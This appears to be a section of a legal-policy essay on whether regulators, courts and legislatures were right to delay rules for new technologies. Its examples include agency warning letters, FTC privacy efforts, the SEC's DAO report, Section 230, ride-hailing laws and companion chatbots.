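### Threats in place of rules

Regulators who are unsure about a new technology can issue warning letters or guidance that hint at later action, a middle course between waiting and writing binding rules. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defends such threats when an industry is changing quickly and the facts are unclear, because they are easier to revise than rules. Wu thinks they are much harder to justify in a settled industry.

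In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, Cortez (2014) argues that a cautious start can lead to persistently weak regulation, which an agency may not strengthen until a tragedy forces it to. The Food and Drug Administration relied on threats when computerized medical devices appeared, and its position became outdated as computers changed completely. The Federal Communications Commission also began with threats toward internet companies but soon adopted binding rules and enforced them. Cortez accepts threats as a short first step, but suggests that agencies worried about acting too early experiment with the timing of their rules instead.

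Brito (2014) points out that agencies often use informal statements to avoid executive review and other checks. An agency may therefore say that a technology is too new for a formal rule when it mainly wants to avoid these checks.

The FTC's early work on privacy fits both sides of the argument. While the agency was openly considering asking Congress for a law, many more websites began to post privacy notices, as Wu would expect. Then the FTC dropped its request and no general law followed, the outcome Cortez fears. The SEC's 2017 report on the DAO was also a warning, but the agency did not propose rules for token sales until 2026, a nine-year delay that is hard to justify using Wu's defense of threats.

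### Courts, legislatures and regulators compared

Courts provide the weakest evidence that claims of novelty delayed enforcement. Judges usually rejected the broadest claims early in a case and applied existing law. The New Zealand tobacco case is an exception. Arguments about jurisdiction or immunity can also delay a case by a year or two, as Joseph Gutnick's libel suit showed. Those delays matter to a victim with medical bills, but they are much shorter than the decades smokers waited.

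There is moderately strong evidence that claims of novelty led legislatures to delay enforcement. Congress cited the internet's novelty in the text of Section 230, and courts then dismissed claims that earlier law might have allowed. But Congress also wanted to fix the rule that had exposed Prodigy to liability because it moderated content. The evidence is weaker for state ride-hailing laws and Proposition 22, because money and public demand could have produced them without any theory about technology companies.

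Regulators fall in between, since claims of novelty helped delay some of them but not others. The 1997 White House paper is unusually clear proof that officials moved slowly partly because they thought a technology was different. Other regulators heard similar claims and acted anyway, as California's did with Uber in 2010. Elections explain the timing of several later reversals better than any change in the technology does.

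### When waiting made sense

Waiting before writing new rules can be sensible. In the late 1960s and 1970s, some international lawyers proposed whole new legal systems for weather modification. Crootof and Ard note that the expected technology never arrived, so the work would have been wasted. Delay can also let lawmakers learn which harms occur.

Delay risks letting an industry become too established to change. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) observes that no organized group opposed regulation of fracking or e-cigarettes before those industries grew, and that strict rules may no longer be possible even if evidence later justifies them. Yet agencies generally must gather a lot of information before issuing a rule, which is hardest when a technology is new. Crootof and Ard give the example of home appliances and voting machines that went online without security rules. These devices remain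 vulnerable to hacking, and replacing them would cost more than their owners want to spend.

Waiting is easiest to defend when the likely harm is small or reversible, victims can still use ordinary law, and officials check whether the wait is working. The FTC met most of those conditions between 1997 and 2000. It surveyed websites, sued GeoCities and got Congress to protect children first. Congress went beyond waiting when it passed Section 230, which took away claims that people might otherwise have brought. Waiting to write special rules for companion chatbots was reasonable in early 2023, when little was known about how people would use them. It was much harder to justify for products used by children after Sewell Setzer died in February 2024, even though his mother could sue without a new law.
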